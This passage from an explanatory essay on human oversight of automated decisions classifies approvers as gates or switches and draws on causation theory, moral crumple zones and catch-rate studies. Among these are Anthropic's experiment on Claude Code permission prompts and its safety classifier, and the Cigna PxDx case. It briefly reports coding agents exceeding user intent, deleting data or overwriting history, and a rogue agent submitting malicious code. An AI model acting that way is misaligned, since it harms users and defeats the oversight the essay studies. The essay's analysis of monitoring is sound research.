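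Baum and Laux address this case directly and classify the same officer as in the loop. They hold that a mandatory sign-off is a gate, "however routine" it is, because the output can't take effect without it.

The oracle model also classes the objecting officer's role as trivial monitoring, since this officer too can only stop a suspension or let it through. It therefore puts both versions of the job in one category, although the no-response test separates them. In an ordinary car, a route planner's suggestion has no effect until the driver follows it, so the driver is a gate. If the car drove itself and set off unless the passenger canceled, the passenger would be a switch. The oracle model counts both of these roles as trivial monitoring too.

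In the analysis by Chiodo and colleagues, a system that asks and waits looks the same as one that keeps going until somebody interrupts it. This is partly because halting does not count as an output, and partly because they also treat an uninvited intervention as a query, since what prompted the human's input makes no difference to the computation. They acknowledge in a footnote that evaluating safety requires taking the difference between the two systems into account.

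Their answer also depends on whether a refusal counts as an output. If the officer's refusal triggered a letter confirming the claimant's entitlement for another year, the process would have two possible outputs, a suspension and a confirmation. The query would then be real and the officer's role would become endpoint action, even though the officer's power to stop a suspension would not have changed. A loan officer who must send every applicant either an offer or a rejection has a real query without any such change to the process.

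The oracle model becomes harder to apply when people behave predictably. Chiodo and colleagues argue that the bank in the SCHUFA case seemed to be performing endpoint action but slipped back into trivial monitoring by deferring to the credit score. They reason that a bank that accepts everyone above a certain score and rejects everyone below it is itself working like a program. This describes such a bank well, but it doesn't fit well with a definition based on possible answers, because the bank could have answered differently. Baum and Laux avoid this difficulty by separating the role from how someone performs it. The drawback is that the input of an officer who has stopped thinking still counts as required.

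The oracle model captures how much of the result can come from the human, which the no-response test misses. An officer who may only sign or refuse can't replace a suspension with a small deduction, even when that is obviously the right answer, but an officer who chooses between a suspension, a deduction and a request for documents can. Baum and Laux call both officers gates if the process waits for them, though the second can contribute far more to the result.

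Even a real query doesn't guarantee that the human has a meaningful role. Chiodo and colleagues give the example of a program that asks a human what 1 + 1 is. The query can be real, because the answer may affect the output, but the program could have worked out the answer alone.

The no-response test shows what happens to a claimant when the officer is late or absent, which the oracle model leaves out. The two accounts cover different questions, so a designer can combine them. The table combines them for the agency, using the three setups loosely.

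| What the officer can contribute | The process waits for the officer (gate) | The process goes ahead without the officer (switch) |
|---|---|---|
| Let the output through or stop it (trivial monitoring) | Signs or refuses each suspension | May object before the end of the day |
| Choose the result (endpoint action) | Must choose between a suspension, a deduction and a request for documents | May replace the suspension with one of the other two before the end of the day |
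| Answer questions along the way (involved interaction) | The model asks about each doubtful entry in the record and waits for a reply | The model asks, but uses its own best guess wherever the officer doesn't reply |

If the agency gave the objecting officer the power to choose a deduction instead, a careful officer could reach better decisions, but the new power would make no difference on a day when the officer was ill.

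## Classifying the difficult cases

The no-response test is easy to apply to the benefits officer because one person handles every case and the system always does the same thing when that person doesn't respond. In many other approval systems, a request may expire, a batch may wait for a week, the software may refer only some cases, or a colleague may sign instead. The auditor can still ask what happens if the person does nothing, but has to specify how long to wait, which cases to include and who is assumed not to respond.

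### Requests that expire

Suppose the agency replaces the daily list with a separate request for the officer to approve each suspension. A request expires after three working days.

Suppose a system asks an officer to approve the suspension of a payment, and the request expires after three days. If an expired request counts as a yes, a request that the officer ignores on Monday stops the payment on Thursday. The officer is then on the loop, with three days to veto the suspension, even though the button is labelled "Approve". Approving early only makes the suspension start sooner. If an expired request counts as a no, the payment continues unless the officer approves the suspension, so the officer is in the loop.

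A tester who looked before the deadline would see a pending request and a payment still running in both versions, so the test has to run past the deadline. It also needs repeating, because the difference may depend on one setting. In one evening, an administrator clearing a backlog could change every required approval into a power to intervene, without changing what the officer sees on screen.

Some systems pass an expired request to a supervisor. The auditor then has to check what happens when the last person asked doesn't respond. If the supervisor's request also expires and the system treats that as approval, the suspension goes ahead without a response from the supervisor or the person first asked.

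When an unanswered case automatically becomes a "no", the officer is in the loop only if "no" leaves things as they were. Suppose people apply to the agency for a new benefit, and any application left unanswered by the deadline gets a rejection letter. The rejection takes effect without the officer, who can prevent it by approving the application in time. The officer is therefore in the loop for awards, which require approval, and on the loop for rejections, which happen unless the officer intervenes.

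### Batches held for review

The agency could instead collect a week's proposals and hold them until Friday. The batch would contain about 2,500 proposals, 25 of them wrong. If the officer is away on Friday and the batch stays on hold, the officer's approval is required, so the officer is in the loop. If the batch goes out that evening anyway, the officer is on the loop, with only the power to intervene before it goes out.

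Baum and Laux call review before release "synchronous with latency" because the person can intervene before the output takes effect, however long it has been waiting. They list this as a form of being on the loop, but their example is of decisions "released only after batch review". If the release can't happen without the review, Baum and Laux's own definition puts the reviewer in the loop. The on-the-loop label fits only if the batch goes out on schedule whether or not anyone has reviewed it.

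An officer who can only release or hold the whole batch is still in the loop, however large the batch is, because no suspension takes effect without the officer's approval. But the batch's size matters to the claimants. To protect the 25 people who are entitled to their money, the officer would also have to hold back 2,475 correct suspensions.

The timing of payments can change the classification. Suppose the system enters suspensions every day, and the officer reviews them on Friday and can reverse them. The review comes too late to prevent a missed payment for a claimant who was due to be paid on Wednesday, but the officer still holds a veto over the suspension of a payment due the following Monday.

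### Systems that refer only uncertain cases

Suppose the model attaches a confidence score to each proposal. Above 90%, the system suspends the payment at once. Below that, it sends the case to the officer and waits for a signature. On a day with 500 proposals, it might suspend 450 payments at once and send 50 cases to the officer.

If the officer does nothing, 450 people lose their payments and 50 keep them, so Y(x, nothing) is a suspension for some x and no output for others. The officer is therefore neither a gate nor a switch for the whole process. A gate must be necessary in every run, but 450 suspensions happen without the officer. A switch requires every default run to produce an output, and 50 of them produce none.

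Treating the two streams as separate processes resolves the difficulty for the auditor. The officer must approve the referred proposals before they take effect and has no role in the others. The referral is also an output, because it determines whether a person ever sees the claimant's file. The software alone decides which proposals to refer, using a threshold that somebody set in advance.

To split a process like this, the auditor has to divide the cases by something settled before the officer acts, such as the confidence score. Otherwise splitting could turn any switch into a gate. Under the objection rule, for example, someone could define a process containing only "payments saved by an objection", and the officer would be necessary for every one of them.

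People routinely call these systems human-in-the-loop. *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration* (Qi, Schölkopf and Jin, 2024) uses the term for a design in which the model's confident outputs become final decisions and only uncertain cases go to a reviewer. Chiodo and colleagues discuss a published list of human-in-the-loop designs that includes "Active Moderation", where people take over the cases the machine can't handle reliably. An agency could use the same label while 90% of its suspensions happened without anyone seeing them. If three of the day's five wrong proposals had high confidence scores, even the most careful officer could not stop those three.

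The agency could hold the confident cases until the evening so that the officer can object to them. The officer would then have the power to stop those decisions, while the rest would still require the officer's approval. The share of cases that bypass the officer can also change without anyone deciding to change it. If a retrained model is more confident, 480 cases a day might bypass the officer instead of 450.

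### When any one of several people can approve

The agency hires a second officer so that illness no longer holds up suspensions. Kim and Lee see the same queue, and the system suspends a payment as soon as either of them signs.

If either Kim or Lee does nothing, the other signs and the payment stops. Neither person's approval is required individually, but no payment can stop unless at least one of them signs.

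Whether Kim can prevent a suspension depends on how the system treats a refusal. If a refusal closes the case, Kim can stop a suspension that Lee would have signed, provided Kim reviews the case first. Kim then acts as a switch on a process that includes Lee. If a refusal leaves the case in the queue, Kim can't stop the suspension alone, because Lee can still sign it. If the system required both signatures, each officer would be a gate, because either could block the suspension by refusing to sign.

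Philosophers and lawyers have long known why removing one person at a time gives odd results here. Under the but-for test, an act is a cause of an injury only if the injury would not have happened without the act. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) calls this perhaps the most widely used test of causation in cases about civil wrongs. In *Causation*, Lewis (1973) built a theory on a similar idea from David Hume. As Baltimore (2011) restates it, one event depends causally on another if the first would not have occurred without the second, and a chain of such dependences links a cause to its effect.

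Suppose Kim and Lee sign the same wrong suspension at the same moment, and either signature alone would have been enough. By the but-for test, neither signature caused the suspension, although it could not have happened without at least one of them. In the later *Postscripts to "Causation"*, Lewis calls such events redundant causes and gives the example of a man shot simultaneously by eight members of a firing squad. Lewis thought that common sense has no firm answer in some of these cases, and he was willing to accept the answer given by whichever theory did best on the clearer ones.

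The chain of dependences helps when one officer signs before another who would also have signed. Suppose Kim signs at 10:00, which removes the case from the queue, and the system sends a stop order at 10:01. Lee would have signed at 11:00. The suspension doesn't depend directly on Kim's signature, because Lee would have supplied another. But it does depend on the stop order, since by 10:01 Lee could no longer reach the case. The stop order depends on Kim's signature, so the suspension depends on that signature indirectly.

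Philosophers call this pattern preemption. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation*, Lewis later revised his theory fairly radically because of doubts about how it handled preemption.

### Causes under changed circumstances

Halpern and Pearl (2008), in *Causes and Explanations*, keep the counterfactual idea but let the test take place under changed circumstances. They describe a process by equations. For the two officers the equation is S = K or L, where K and L are 1 if Kim and Lee sign, and S is 1 if the payment stops. In simplified form, Kim's signature is an actual cause of the suspension if it meets four conditions:

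- Kim signed and the payment stopped.
- There is some setting of the other factors under which the payment would have continued if Kim had not signed.
- With Kim's signature in place, the payment still stops under that setting, even if any of the intermediate steps keep the values they actually had.
- The description of the cause contains nothing superfluous.

Setting L to 0 turns the equation into S = K, so the suspension depends on Kim's signature, which is therefore a cause. Lee's signature is a cause by the same reasoning. Halpern and Pearl give the example of a forest that burns down after two arsonists each drop a match, when either match would have been enough.

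The third condition prevents the test from counting too many things as causes. In another example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's gets there first. If Suzy had not thrown, the shattering would have depended on Billy's throw. But Billy's rock never hit the bottle, and if we hold that fact fixed and remove Suzy's throw, the bottle doesn't break. Billy's throw is therefore not a cause. This works only if the model has a variable for whose rock hit. The agency's equivalent is a log of which signature triggered the stop order, because a log showing only that both officers signed can't settle the question.

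An officer who signs a suspension request on Monday, when it would have been approved automatically on Thursday, is in a similar position to Suzy. The signature caused the suspension, because the timer never ran out, but the officer is still a switch, because the suspension would have happened without the signature.

Finding the actual cause is therefore a different task from classifying the role. Halpern and Pearl describe their notion as retrospective, since it concerns what caused a particular event, and contrast it with the prospective question of what could make a difference. An auditor who classifies a role is asking a prospective question. Their definition also makes both arsonists causes whether the fire needed one match or two. Likewise, if Kim and Lee both sign, each signature is a cause whether the system requires one or both. But if only Kim would approve a claimant's suspension,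 the payments stop when one signature is enough and continue when both are required.

### Whether a group can be the gate

Baum and Laux define both roles for a single human. The obvious fix is to let a group hold a role. A group is a gate if no output can take effect without a contribution from at least one of its members. Kim and Lee together are a gate because no output can take effect if both are silent.

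As it stands, the definition also admits the group of Kim, Lee and the agency's gardener, so it needs another condition. The group must have no unnecessary members, meaning that if any member were dropped, an output could occur without the rest. Halpern and Pearl require minimality for the same reason, to stop "lighting a match and sneezing" from counting as the cause of a fire.

If a suspension needs signatures from m of n approvers, at least n − m + 1 of them must stay silent to block it. With two approvers and one required signature, both must stay silent. With three approvers and two required signatures, any two can block the suspension by staying silent. A single approver is a gate only when every approver must sign (m = n).

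Halpern and Pearl considered something close to this repair. A purely counterfactual definition would count "one match or the other" as the cause of the fire, but not either match by itself. They ruled out such either-or causes but admitted they had no strong intuition about them.

Halpern's 2015 revision of the definition, which *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) uses, allows the test to hold other factors fixed only at their actual values. If Lee's signature has to stay, removing Kim's changes nothing, so neither signature is a cause by itself. With both removed, the payment continues, so the two together are the cause, which fits the idea of the pair as the gate.

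Whether Kim's signature alone counts as a cause therefore depends on the theory of causation. *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality* (2017) defines overdetermination relative to a chosen theory.

The repair means that every suspension needs approval from someone in the group, but not from any particular officer, such as Kim. Either officer can approve a suspension alone, whereas blocking one may take both of them. With ten approvers and a queue that keeps refused cases open, nine officers could refuse a suspension after careful review, and it would still take effect if the tenth signed without reading the case.

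### The person who watches and rightly does nothing

Suppose a system carries out each proposal unless an officer objects. An officer who reads 500 correct proposals and objects to none is still on the loop, because the proposals would have gone ahead without the review. The officer would be in the loop only if the system waited for a click confirming the review before it acted.

Baum and Laux say that such watching makes no causal difference to the outputs but would have stopped a bad one. The first claim seems to conflict with the philosophy of omissions. If the officer had objected to a suspension, the payment would have continued, so by a simple counterfactual test the officer's silence is a cause of all 500 suspensions.

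The conflict arises because the two arguments use different comparisons. Baum and Laux compare an officer who watches with one who is absent, and the outcome is the same. In the argument about omissions, the comparison is between an officer who stays silent and one who objects, and the outcome differs.

Lewis considers three ways to include omissions in a theory of causation, and leaves problems unresolved in each. The first accepts that omissions are events, although such an event could happen in countless dissimilar ways. The second denies that they are events and asks what would have happened if the missing kind of event had occurred. The third identifies the omission with whatever the person did instead, so if Fred naps through the time for taking precautions, his omission is the nap.

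For the officer, all of them lead to the question of what an objection would have done. An objection would have had the same effect whether the officer had read the file or slept, so a theory of omissions can't distinguish good watching from bad. Baum and Laux's second point does distinguish them, because it concerns what would have happened to a wrong proposal.

Counting omissions as causes also brings in too many people. Halpern and Pearl discuss a plant that dies because Billy doesn't water it as he promised. Vladimir Putin didn't water it either, but they let whoever builds the causal model exclude possibilities too ridiculous to consider. They find it less clear what to say about the owner's sister, who had a key to the house and came by. A clerk who can open the agency's objection screen but has no duty to check it is in much the same position. An investigator has to know whose job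 it was to object before singling out the officer's silence as a cause.

### Someone who would have intervened

Frankfurt's *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility* (1969) describes a person in almost the same position as the watching officer. Frankfurt was attacking the principle that people are morally responsible for what they have done only if they could have done otherwise (as stated in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility and the Principle of Alternative Possibilities*, 2020).

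In Frankfurt's example, Black wants Jones to do something and is ready to make him do it if Jones is about to decide against it. Jones decides to do it on his own, so Black never steps in. Jones could not have done otherwise, but Frankfurt argues that he is still fully responsible, because "everything happened just as it would have happened without Black's presence".

If the model is Jones and the officer is Black, the example supports both parts of Baum and Laux's claim. The officer contributed nothing to Thursday's suspensions, just as Black contributed nothing to what Jones did. But the officer's readiness to intervene ruled out some outcomes, because a wrong suspension that the officer would have noticed could not have gone through.

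The comparison has limits. Frankfurt makes Black an excellent judge of what Jones will do, but we can't assume the same of an officer with 500 files. Frankfurt also notes that a machine could replace Black. Similarly, an automatic check that blocked certain suspensions would change what could happen, so this benefit of watching doesn't require a human watcher.

Philosophers still argue about such examples. *Responsibility and the Ability to Do Otherwise* sets out the objection that Jones keeps a "flicker" of freedom, because Jones could have shown the sign that would have prompted Black to act. Alvarez, in *Actions, Thought-Experiments and the 'Principle of Alternate Possibilities'*, argues that the examples are inconsistent, because nothing could cause a person to perform an action that they cannot avoid performing. Neither objection much weakens the comparison. The flicker has a counterpart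 at the agency, since the model can still put the wrong person on the list. Alvarez's objection is about causing a person to act, but the officer only has to keep a payment running, which doesn't involve forcing anyone to act.

Frankfurt's argument is also useful when the power to intervene turns out not to work. Suppose the objection button has stopped working and nobody knows. An officer notices a wrong suspension but ignores it in order to leave early. The officer could not have saved the payment, but that isn't why they did nothing, so they are to blame for the choice. A colleague who gave up after months of ignored objections has a much better excuse. This fits Frankfurt's replacement principle, which excuses people who acted *only* because they could not have done otherwise.

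### Who answers for what a switch lets through

Now suppose the button works, and a wrong suspension goes through because the officer didn't object. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, warns against holding only the officer responsible. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, a human operator with limited control absorbs the blame for a failure, which protects the technological system.

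One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. The operators shut off emergency pumps because they thought too much water was flowing. The control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level in the steam generator tank, and managers had ignored persistent trouble with the filters. Early headlines blamed human error.

Elish finds the same pattern in the crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots failed to recover from a stall. News reports focused on the pilots, although Airbus had recognized the icing problem and begun replacing the sensors.

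After the fatal Uber crash of 2018, attention quickly turned to the employee at the wheel. Uber's self-driving mode had disabled the Volvo's own safety features, which would probably have stopped the car in time. Criminal liability fell on the employee, and Chiodo and colleagues object that the law did not hold the company accountable.

Each of these operators was supposed to step in when automation failed, but a required approval can also create a crumple zone. Elish mentions that Tesla proposed in 2015 to have drivers approve each automatic lane change by using the turn signal, which would have left responsibility with the driver.

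Elish accepts that operators make serious mistakes, and says that the operators' actions at Three Mile Island made the accident worse. Elish's objection is that their share of the blame exceeded their share of the control. Chiodo and colleagues make an exception for people who were malicious or seriously negligent, though even then they expect designers to have provided safeguards.

Elish further limits the idea to public perceptions of blame, particularly in the United States, rather than legal liability. It also doesn't apply to every failure. In the 1980s, the Therac-25 radiation therapy machine gave patients massive overdoses while indicating to the technicians that it had delivered no dose. The technicians couldn't see the malfunction, and the press blamed the computer. An officer with a working objection button is much easier to blame, because everyone can see that they could have objected.

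Qi and colleagues propose rules for dividing responsibility in systems that refer uncertain cases to a human. They measure the overall blame for using such a system by how much more likely a wrong decision is than in a human-only process, with a discount for the money or effort saved. If errors rose from 1% to 3%, the measure would be two percentage points before the discount. The human is responsible for a particular error if the system referred the case. If it didn't, the AI and whoever designed the referral mechanism are responsible, even if a human would have made the same mistake.

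The designers are rightly included among those responsible. But making reviewers responsible for every error in the cases referred to them recreates the moral crumple zone, because they would be blamed however little time or information they had. Sharing responsibility with the AI doesn't help a claimant much either, since a model can't pay compensation.

Chiodo and colleagues cite British cases about workers who developed mesothelioma, a deadly cancer, after exposure to asbestos at several employers. Nobody could establish which exposure had caused the disease, so a but-for test could not identify the employer at fault. In 2006 the House of Lords set each employer's liability in proportion to the exposure that occurred there. Chiodo and colleagues suggest a similar approach when a human and a machine have exchanged so many inputs that nobody can separate their contributions.

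Responsibility is easier to assign when the human makes one decision at the end, but it may still be assigned wrongly. Moral crumple zones tend to form where people can see one person's decision but not the decisions behind it.

At the agency, responsibility should follow what each party controlled. The officer could object but had less than a minute per file in an eight-hour day, and should answer for errors that a conscientious person would have caught in that time. The agency set the workload and decided that payments would stop unless the officer objected. It should answer for every wrong suspension, including those for which the officer is also to blame.

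### The cases side by side

| Arrangement | If the person does nothing | Classification | What would change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request expires into a yes | The payment stops at the deadline | Switch | Expiry into a no |
| Request expires into a no | The payment continues | Gate | Expiry into a yes, or a "no" that itself takes something away |
| Batch needs a signature | The batch waits | Gate | Release on a schedule |
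| Batch goes out on a schedule | The payments stop after the delay | Switch | A required signature, or a review after payments are missed |
| Only uncertain cases go to the officer | Confident suspensions go ahead and referred ones wait | Gate for referred cases, no role in the others | A veto window for the confident cases |
| Either of two officers can sign | The other officer signs | The pair is a gate, but neither officer is | Requiring both signatures |
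| Officer watches and rightly does nothing | The same payments stop | Switch | A required confirmation |

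## Estimating what a required approval catches

If the officer at the benefits agency must sign each suspension, no payment stops without a signature. The arrangement guarantees nothing more, because a careless signature stops a payment just as well as a careful one. To find out how many wrong suspensions get through, the agency has to estimate how often the officer notices them:

wrong outputs released = outputs × error rate × (1 − catch rate)

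The error rate is the share of the machine's proposals that are wrong, and the catch rate is the share of those wrong proposals that the human stops. The agency's model makes 10,000 proposals a month and 1% are wrong, so the officer approves 100 × (1 − catch rate) wrong suspensions a month. That leaves 50 people a month without money they are entitled to if the officer catches half the errors, and 100 if the officer signs everything, the same as with no officer.

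The catch rate depends heavily on how much time the officer has for each proposal. Breaks, meetings and phone calls might leave six hours a day for 500 proposals, or about 43 seconds each. Suppose a proper check takes five minutes, because the officer has to open the file, compare dates and look for letters that the model didn't take into account. The officer can then check 72 cases a day. If they catch 90% of the wrong proposals among those 72 and sign the other 428 unread, the overall catch rate is 0.9 × 72/500, or about 13%. About 87 wrong suspensions a month still go out, even though the officer is skilled and works hard all day. The agency would protect just as many claimants without an officer if it cut the model's error rate from 1% to 0.87%.

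The officer could instead sign only the 72 cases they have checked. They would then release only 1,440 proposals a month, so fewer than two wrong suspensions would get through. The other 8,560 proposals would wait. A required approval gives a conscientious officer this option, but managers who see the backlog are unlikely to tolerate it for long.

### A dangerous command among the routine ones

One of the largest measurements of a human catch rate comes from software development. Coding agents are AI systems that write programs and run commands on a user's computer. Many ask permission before running a command, so each prompt is a required approval. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment on these prompts with 1,053 professional testers. Anthropic makes Claude Code, a coding agent, and hired the testers through a research vendor.

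The testers worked on coding in an environment built for the study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behavior. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of its original text, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous command did not run even if the tester approved it. Anthropic then compared the testers with "auto mode", in which an AI classifier checks each proposed command and decides whether to block it.

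Only 143 of the 1,053 testers refused the dangerous command, a catch rate of 13.6%. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% of those after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate stayed flat regardless of session length.

Two different weaknesses could explain these results. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an earlier engineering article, describes approval fatigue, in which people who approve many prompts stop paying close attention to them. The fall from 17% to 5% fits that description. But fatigue can't easily explain why about 83% of testers approved a dangerous command early in the session, when they had seen few prompts. That looks more like automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's proposal with too little checking. A rest break might help with fatigue,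 but it would do little for someone who never checked the commands.

Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late figures come from different people. Sessions with more than 50 prompts may have differed from short ones in other ways.

Anthropic also reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that a human approved, and that humans refused six that the classifier allowed. The other counts in the table can be calculated by subtraction.

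| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

Requiring approval from both the classifier and the human would have stopped 943 of the 1,053 commands, or 89.6%. The classifier alone stopped 89.0%, so adding the human raises the catch rate by about half a percentage point.

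If the human and the classifier made their mistakes independently, the joint catch rate would be 1 − (0.864 × 0.110), or 90.5%, which is higher than the actual rate. But the testers refused about 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked and only 5% of those it allowed, so the commands that got past the classifier seem to have been harder for people too. A designer who adds a human check to an automated one should measure how many of the machine's misses the human catches, because an estimate based on the human's overall catch rate is likely to be too high.

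### How far the experiment can be trusted

The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less reason to read a command than a developer who might lose a month's work. They also lacked some of the knowledge that makes a real user's approval valuable, because only the user knows for certain what they meant to ask for.

That knowledge could help a user catch the classifier's mistakes. In the engineering article, Anthropic tested an earlier version of the classifier on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what an employee wanted, and it missed 17% of them. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognized the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) hasn't agreed to overwrite the project's history, and could easily catch the mistake by reading the approval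 prompt carefully. The experiment's "clearly dangerous" commands gave testers little chance to use such knowledge, so the extra half a point may understate what an attentive user would add.

Anthropic was also studying its own product, and it published the results to explain why it was making auto mode the default. The company has a commercial interest in fewer interruptions, and says in the same article that business users who adopt auto mode complete about 25% more code changes. The counts may still be right, but outside researchers should repeat the experiment with a different agent and commands they choose themselves.

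Anthropic found a similar pattern in real use. Among sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment, because users chose their own mode and an AI model graded the harm.

In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the software developer Willison (2026) accepts that constant requests for confirmation don't produce safe behavior, but points out that the classifier still let 11% of the dangerous commands through. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems.

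### Approving a step or approving a plan

People seem to review an agent's plans very differently from its single actions. Anthropic found that Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts for single actions but reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval.

A permission prompt interrupts work already under way. It shows one command, often in technical notation, and the user may have to make dozens or hundreds of these decisions a day. A plan usually arrives before the work begins and sets out the goal and main steps, which the user can compare with what they wanted. Users see fewer plans than prompts, and each plan is worth a few minutes of review.

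However, the 39% is not a catch rate, because many of the rejected plans were probably safe and the user just preferred another approach. Nobody planted dangerous plans among the good ones, so the figures can't show how many dangerous ones a user would notice. They do show that people who rarely refuse one kind of request are quite willing to refuse another.

The agency could use this by asking the officer to approve the reasons for suspensions as well as the suspensions themselves. If the 500 proposals on Monday's list rest on 20 different reasons, such as "a new employer reported wages", the officer could spend 18 minutes on each reason. They might discover that one employer had sent last year's wages by mistake, and protect everyone affected at once. But they would be unlikely to notice that the model had confused one claimant with a neighbor of the same name, because that error appears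 only in the individual file.

Approval of a plan covers only what the plan contains. If an agent gets permission to "tidy the project folder" and later decides to delete a database, the user's approval of the plan doesn't count as approval of the deletion.

Too many small requests can even lead people to remove the approval requirement. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without asking. Nearly all of them had a rule broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skipped permission prompts. The company may still describe its product as asking for approval, but these sessions did not require it.

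Human review can still work. Out-Law reports that in July 2026 a maintainer refused malicious code from an AI agent that the UK AI Security Institute was testing. However, SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026) credits a student who had warned the maintainer.

### What an approval rate can't show

Anthropic takes an approval rate of 97% as a sign that many users approve prompts by reflex. It also acknowledges that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands, which a careful user would approve too.

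At the agency, even a perfect officer would sign 99% of the proposals. An officer with the testers' catch rate of 13.6%, who never refuses a correct proposal, would sign 99.86%. The approval rates differ by less than one percentage point, but the second officer would protect about 14 people a month instead of 100.

A lower approval rate isn't proof of care either. Suppose a manager worries about rubber-stamping and tells the officer to refuse at least 1% of proposals. If the officer is in a hurry, they can refuse 100 at random. Their approval rate will then match a perfect colleague's, but on average only one of the 100 will be a wrong suspension, which is a catch rate of 1%.

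An auditor learns more from approval times, at least when they are very short. Nobody can read a claimant's file in two seconds. Long times are less informative, because the officer may have stepped away with the case open on the screen.

### Pilots who agreed to the wrong thing

Reviewers who take each approval seriously can also miss errors. Olson and Sarter (2001), in *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, studied cockpit automation that proposes an action and requires the pilot's consent. They asked 30 Boeing 757 pilots to fly eight descents while responding to instructions from air traffic control (clearances).

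In every descent, either the clearance included incompatible goals or the automation carried out a sound clearance inappropriately. The pilots often failed to notice the problem, especially under time pressure, and let the proposed actions go ahead. They did particularly badly when the automation was at fault, and were most likely to miss the fault when the automation did more than they expected.

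Olson and Sarter attribute the misses to poor feedback from the system and to the pilots' difficulty in predicting what it would do next. Approval fatigue is a poor explanation, because these pilots were not clicking through hundreds of prompts. In a later review, *Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation*, Olson (2001) explains that pilots in highly automated cockpits tend to check the displays where they expect a change. If a pilot selects a different runway, for instance, some flight computers also delete the altitude limits stored for the descent. The pilot checks the runway, finds it correct, and doesn't look at the altitudes.

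Something similar could easily happen at the agency. Suppose signing a suspension also cancels the claimant's free prescriptions, because another department's software treats the suspended payment as the end of the claim. The officer could check every fact about the payment and still approve the loss of the prescriptions, because the screen doesn't show it. More time per case would not help much, since the screen would have to list every effect of signing.

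People can also miss an error when the information they need to catch it is available in the system. Olson cites a simulator study in which nearly 25% of the pilots who opened the page they needed still missed the error, because the page was cluttered with similar-looking numbers. In another simulator study, from 1999, software automatically loaded each clearance into the aircraft's computer. Pilots who used it were less likely to notice an instruction to "descend" to an altitude above their current one. They knew less about the aircraft's current state, apparently because they hadn't entered the clearances themselves.

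Olson (1999), in *Supporting Coordination in Widely Distributed Cognitive Systems*, a doctoral thesis on the same subject, found that both high trust in air traffic control and low trust in the automation went with poor detection of conflicts. Too much trust in machines, which is often given as the explanation for automation bias, therefore doesn't explain all of this evidence. Telling officers to be suspicious of the model may do less than giving them something specific to compare its proposal with.

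### Cigna's doctors and the 1.2 seconds

In many US states, a health insurer can't legally refuse a claim on medical grounds until one of its doctors has reviewed it. In March 2023, the news organization ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, reported on how Cigna, one of the country's largest insurers, handled some of these refusals.

Cigna's system, called PxDx (for "procedure to diagnosis"), compares the test or treatment on a bill with the patient's diagnosis. If the combination isn't acceptable under Cigna's list, the claim goes to a medical director, a doctor employed by the company, who signs the denial. According to internal documents that ProPublica reviewed, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 requests for payment this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Former employees said that the doctors signed in batches without opening patient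 files. One former Cigna doctor said "We literally click and submit" and that 50 denials took ten seconds.

At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 denials take 100 hours of doctors' time, compared with almost 3,600 hours at the 43 seconds available to the benefits officer. ProPublica's sources said an insurer might prefer the shorter time because an ordinary denial, in which a nurse and a doctor examine the claim, could cost a few hundred dollars to process, about as much as many of the tests. Cigna had paid for those tests when it had no cheap way to refuse them.

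Cigna (2023) objects that the reporting misrepresented the process. It describes PxDx as simple software that matches codes for about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, without algorithms or artificial intelligence. It reports that 94% of the claims subject to the check are paid automatically, and that medical directors review those whose codes don't match. Because the check takes place after treatment, Cigna says it denies nobody care, and a doctor can resubmit a refused claim with a corrected code.

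The doctor's role is the same whether or not the software counts as AI. By Cigna's account, a doctor must approve denials but not payments of matching claims.

Patients sued Cigna in California in 2023. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), filed with the US District Court for the Eastern District of California, the plaintiffs allege "superficial rubber-stamping by physicians". Cigna replies in the same report that the 1.2-second figure is inaccurate, and that medical directors look at the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information submitted with the claim before they approve a denial.

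Cigna also argued that it met the health plans' requirement for a decision by a medical director because its doctors used the system. Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025) reports that Judge Dale Drozd rejected this argument, finding that the plans' wording did not let an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". Drozd let claims for breach of fiduciary duty and unfair competition go forward, but dismissed the claims for wrongful denial of benefits. At that stage a judge decides only whether the allegations are plausible, so the ruling didn't settle how carefully the doctors worked.

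The case was still some way from trial in August 2026. In their *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), the two sides reported that Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. They proposed that the plaintiffs ask by October 29 to represent a class of patients, and that Cigna respond by January 11, 2027. A similar lawsuit was under way in Connecticut.

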